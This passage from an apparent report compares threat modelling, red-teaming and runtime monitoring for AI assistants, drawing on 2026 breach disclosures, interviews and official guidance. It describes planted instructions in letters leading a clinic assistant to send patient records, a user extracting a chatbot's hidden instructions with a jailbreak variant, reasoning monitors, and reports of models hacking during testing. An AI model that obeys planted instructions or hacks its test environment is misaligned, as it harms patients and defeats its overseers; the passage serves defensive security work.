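Anyone can draw the path of a breach after it has happened. A fairer test is whether someone had recorded that path beforehand, and how many other paths looked equally plausible at the time. EchoLeak passes the first part because of the 2024 flaw, and OpenAI had its own records from May to July. No comparable record is known for Anthropic's open connection, which both companies had overlooked.

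The other part is harder to answer. An analyst who had listed OpenAI's package service in April would also have listed its web cache, its cloud infrastructure and its private network links, and would have had to decide which to close first. The clinic's 52 candidate threats pose the same problem. If the clinic has a leak, one of those threats will look obvious in hindsight, and people will forget that it was hard to pick out from the other 51.

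Hindsight also makes tests and monitors look better than they are. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI revised and expanded the system after studying the incident. CAISI avoided this problem by measuring its new attacks on tasks it had set aside. A similar test of the monitor would use incidents its developers hadn't seen and count its false alarms on harmless runs.

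### Threats that never became incidents

Incidents are also a biased sample of threats. Suppose the clinic's system has 100 threats. The analysts find 70 and the testers find 40, with 28 found by both, and the clinic closes all 82 they found. Every later incident will come from the remaining 18. Someone who studied only the incidents would conclude that both methods had missed everything, although the analysts found nearly twice as many threats as the testers.

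In the real cases, however, people had found some of the threats and left them open. We can't tell poor detection from poor follow-up by counting incidents unless we also have records from before the breach. OpenAI published such records, which show that its staff had seen both the message board and the route to the internet, but that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not see the board's significance.

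Which incidents become public depends on who looks for them. OpenAI disclosed its breach on 21 July, Anthropic on 30 July and AISI on 4 August. A second testing organisation reported further cases on the same day as AISI, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The disclosures came close together partly because the first one set off a search. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern".

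The 2026 cases also come from tests in which the evaluators had disabled safeguards and kept detailed records, so they can't show how often incidents occur when assistants are in ordinary use. There, the safeguards are on, but an incident may leave less evidence.

Anthropic's review is the least affected by this selection, because it started from a defined set of runs rather than a known victim. Developers could do the same for threats caught before release by publishing what analysts and testers each found, when they found it, and whether anyone closed the path.

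## Surveys and official guidance: how the two methods are used

Organisations rarely publish what their analysts found before a release, so researchers usually have to ask analysts how they work. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues interviewed 13 security specialists from seven large organisations in finance, transport, energy, the marine sector and government for *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (2024). The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sponsored the study and supplied the contacts.

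### Threat modelling in seven Dutch organisations

The interviews ran from August 2022 to February 2023. ChatGPT came out in the middle of that period, so the answers describe threat modelling for ordinary software, before companies widely used AI agents.

A typical session brings together the developers, the product owner, an architect and a facilitator from the security team. They draw the system, sometimes only on a whiteboard, and then look for threats. STRIDE is the most common aid, but teams mostly use its six categories to prompt discussion and don't necessarily check each one against each element. *Threat modeling in Dutch organizations* (Sion, Verreydt and Yskout, 2023), a fuller report on the same interviews, adds that teams also draw on experts' background knowledge and on facilitators who challenge them. The students whose recall averaged 36% followed a stricter procedure than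 these teams do, so we can't infer from their result what share of threats these sessions find.

Drawing a diagram of the system is a large part of the work, because the system's documentation is almost never up to date. One interviewee described starting with a rough outline, and said somebody always points out a missing part that others on the team had never heard of. A group that draws the diagram together may find a missing flow that no later check of the tree would reveal.

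All the interviewees thought teams should revisit their threat models regularly, but most teams make one and seldom update it. None of the organisations had software to prompt a new analysis when a system changed, and security teams were busy with a backlog of high-risk applications already in use. At the clinic, an old threat model would leave out every path through a tool somebody added last month.

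Teams have no strict rule for deciding when they are done. A session usually ends when nobody comes up with a new threat or when the team has covered every element of the diagram. Neither is good evidence that the list is complete. A group can also run out of ideas because it is tired, and the students missed almost two thirds of the threats even though they went through the diagram element by element.

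The interviewees might not see this as a serious flaw, because many of them valued the exercise more than the list. The exercise teaches developers to think about attacks, and one interviewee said of getting started that "you can't really do something wrong". That attitude is sensible for training, but less so if the clinic will use the list to decide which paths to close.

Organisations often follow threat modelling with a penetration test, in which testers try to break into the running system. Interviewees said that a threat model makes the test easier to prepare. The tests also often find threats that the team had already listed but never fixed. OpenAI's staff had similarly seen the message board before the breach. Verreydt and colleagues found that teams mostly followed up on threats ad hoc, depending on their own priorities and those of their product owner.

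One interviewee suggested using the penetration test to check the threat model, by looking for problems that the testers found but the analysts had not listed. This would give an organisation a rough measure of the threat model's recall with little extra work. The figure would be useful because the interviewees found it very hard to show that threat modelling works, and one of them said "It's an article of faith".

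The interviewees did report successes, including a case where a threat model made during a software purchase later prevented a ransomware attack. But most of them were advocates of the method, and the study included no organisation that had tried it and given it up. The interviews are good evidence of what committed practitioners do and believe, but not of what share of threats they find.

### Can anyone list the threats to a language model?

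Some practitioners think that working through a list does not work for AI. In *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*, Hussein Bahmad, who manages penetration tests at the security company NVISO, describes a chatbot with one rule, never to reveal its standing instructions. The team had tested it against known jailbreaks, but two days after launch a user extracted the instructions with a variation on a familiar trick that the automated tests had not included. Bahmad argues that more test prompts would not have solved the problem, because nobody can list every input an attacker might write or every acceptable reply. He wants testers to set bounds on the system's behaviour and check that they hold.

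Bahmad's objection is convincing about triggers, but the chatbot's makers had not overlooked a path. The leak was the one harm they had explicitly ruled out, but they did not know what wording would cause it. The objection is stronger against threat trees when it is hard to settle on a diagram. For example, if an assistant could install new tools, its diagram would change while it was running.

A bound's reliability depends on what enforces it. Bahmad points out that the ordinary software around a model, such as logins, rate limits and output filters, is still deterministic and that testers can check it in the traditional way. A bound that exists only as an instruction to the model is no more reliable than the model.

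An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine goes further, arguing that security staff can offer only statistical assurances about AI, with a lot of uncertainty. That is true of a model's replies but not of every system built around a model, as CaMeL's interpreter shows. The piece still supports threat modelling and recommends newer aids for it, including MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and MAESTRO, a framework that divides an agent into layers.

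### Starting from the damage

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, guidance from 2026, keeps threat modelling but changes where it starts. The analyst first lists what needs protecting, including users' trust and the correctness of answers as well as data, and decides what the system must never do. The analyst then maps how the system really operates, especially how the program assembles the text the model reads. Any point where outside data can influence that text, the system's memory or its actions counts as high-risk by default.

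For very large systems, Microsoft advises deciding which threats to address first by impact alone, rather than multiplying impact by likelihood as analysts have traditionally done. At that scale, something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day. Microsoft uses likelihood to choose what kind of response to prepare, because people can handle rare failures one by one, while frequent ones need automatic controls.

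Microsoft's example isn't a strong argument against multiplying likelihood by impact, because it uses the chance of failure per interaction and leaves out the number of interactions. A one-in-a-million failure happens every day at a company with billions of interactions a day, but a clinic that sends 400 messages a day should expect it about once in seven years. A better reason to put impact first is that the clinic can count the records its assistant can open but can't know the likelihood of an attack in advance.

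Impact alone can't rank all the paths in the clinic's tree, however, because they all end with an outsider getting a record. Counting the records exposed separates some of them. For example, sending one wrong record by mistake is less serious than a stolen login that gives access to 20,000.

That count is also the idea behind Microsoft's recommended defences. Microsoft expects some failures to get through, so it tries to limit the "blast radius", the damage a failure can do. Its recommendations include giving the model as few permissions as possible, listing the outside services it may call, and requiring a person to approve risky or irreversible actions. Microsoft contrasts this with traditional threat modelling, which it says assumes that every risk can be eliminated. That is unfair to the older method, because Schneier's trees compare the costs of different attacks, which would be pointless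 if defenders expected to stop them all.

A shorter companion page, Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling*, acknowledges that these measures make systems more complicated, slow their responses, and take staff time for logging, review and approvals. Neither page reports a test of whether teams that follow the advice find more threats.

### Red-teaming before there is anything to attack

Red-teaming began in military war games, where one group's job was to challenge a plan before anybody acted on it. Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI companies have narrowed it to testing systems they have already built. They want red teams to take part in seven stages of a system's life, from the first idea to its retirement.

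In the first stage, the red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. At the design stage, it would ask how components could interact unexpectedly and how somebody could corrupt or intercept the data flows. If the clinic had consulted a red team before the purchase, the team might have asked why the assistant needs to write to people outside. If the assistant only drafted messages, and doctors addressed and sent them, a planted instruction could no longer make it send a record on its own. Testing the assistant with more letters would not provide that protection, and the clinic could make the change at almost no cost before buying the software.

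But a team that studies data flows on paper is doing architecture analysis, even if it is called a red team. The proposal is therefore more a case for letting people with an attacker's outlook do threat modelling than an alternative to it, and Majumdar and colleagues include threat modelling among their recommendations. The proposal can't replace the later tests either, since nobody can measure how often a model obeys a letter until the model exists. Majumdar and colleagues report no trial of their seven stages, and they concede that methods from conventional security may not work for systems that behave probabilistically.

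### Watching the system in use

People can also notice a threat after release, when it happens. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, argue that red-teaming is necessary but takes place only at intervals. A test covers the attacks its designers thought of at the time, and attackers keep inventing new ones once the system is in use. They conclude that developers should treat failures as a normal part of operation and build systems that detect them.

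Their plan divides an application's work into eight stages, from the user's request to the final answer, and covers 14 categories of threat. For each category, they list possible attacks and the records that would reveal them. To detect planted instructions, the system would log which documents it retrieved, where they came from and whether anyone had altered them, so that investigators could see whether the same document repeatedly appeared before violations. It would also log how often important actions went ahead without approval and how quickly people reversed them, to detect misuse of tools.

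The last of these measures would suit the clinic well. If doctors often cancel messages within a minute of the assistant sending them, something is wrong, and the clinic can find this out without having guessed the trigger. Monitoring could also count the hostile letters that arrive, which a red team can't do, though it would count only those it detects.

Malicious instructions are hard to recognise because, as Zhang and colleagues admit, a legitimate but complicated instruction can look just like one. Suppose the clinic's monitor catches 90% of hostile letters and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. With 73,000 letters a year, of which about seven are hostile, it would raise roughly two false alarms a day, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. Staff would soon stop reading the alarms carefully. Using a language model to inspect every letter also slows the system down, and outsiders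 can't audit the workings of a closed commercial model. The clinic can at least log what its own program sends to the model and what comes back.

Monitoring also finds a threat only once the system has started to act on it. That is acceptable for small errors that staff can correct, but not for errors that can't be undone, such as sending a record to a stranger. Somebody must also act on the monitor's alarms, as OpenAI's early warnings before the Hugging Face breach illustrate. Zhang and colleagues present their plan as a position paper and don't measure how many attacks it would catch.

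### What official texts ask for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to use both methods. The Code is voluntary, and its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies to companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers first identify risks in a structured way, through inventories, scenario analysis and consultation with experts, then analyse them with methods that include simulations and adversarial testing. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that developers must write scenarios showing how each risk they identify could arise in the real world. Such a scenario resembles a path in a threat tree.

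The developer then decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the process until they are, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The law firm Kennedys adds that lighter evaluations continue at set points during the model's life. The Dutch organisations, by contrast, did their threat modelling only once. Testing can also add to the list of risks, at least in METR's (2025) Code-based framework, which includes open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

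The Code is less definite about repeated runs. It requires developers to draw out a model's abilities with state-of-the-art methods that match what likely misusers could do. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the Code's examples, which include extra computing time, tools, fine-tuning and better prompts, but no number of attempts. It also notes that a developer reported "pass@5", the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in five tries, for tests of dangerous biological or chemical knowledge. This k-attempt success rate, with *k* = 5, may be enough to learn what a model can usually do but not what it does rarely.

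The Code would not protect the clinic directly, because it covers models and not the systems that other companies build with them. It also gives particular attention to four kinds of risk that do not include leaked patient records: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Separate rules in the EU's AI Act require high-risk systems to resist adversarial inputs and other attacks, as NVISO explains. The EU has postponed those rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Whether they would apply to the clinic's assistant depends on what the doctors use it for.

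Singapore covers the two tasks in separate documents. Zhang and colleagues took their 14 threat categories from a technical reference on the security of language model applications that was then in preparation there, so analysts will have an official list to work from. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) covers automated evaluations. These mostly measure how well a model performs set tasks, so a model could do well on all of them and still follow instructions in a stranger's letter.

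In the United States, guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also covers both methods, but in separate documents. Verreydt and colleagues note that threat modelling has a prominent role in NIST's framework for secure software development, and Majumdar and colleagues point to a red-teaming exercise in its catalogue of security controls. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework is broader than either. Infosecurity Magazine describes it as built on governance and on mapping, measuring and managing risks. Mapping comes before measuring, as in the EU's Code. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency treats AI red-teaming as one part of ordinary software testing and evaluation, according to Majumdar and colleagues.

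NIST's clearest contribution on repeated runs is the agent hijacking experiment by its center CAISI. The result gives developers a good reason to report more than one attempt, but it doesn't require them to.
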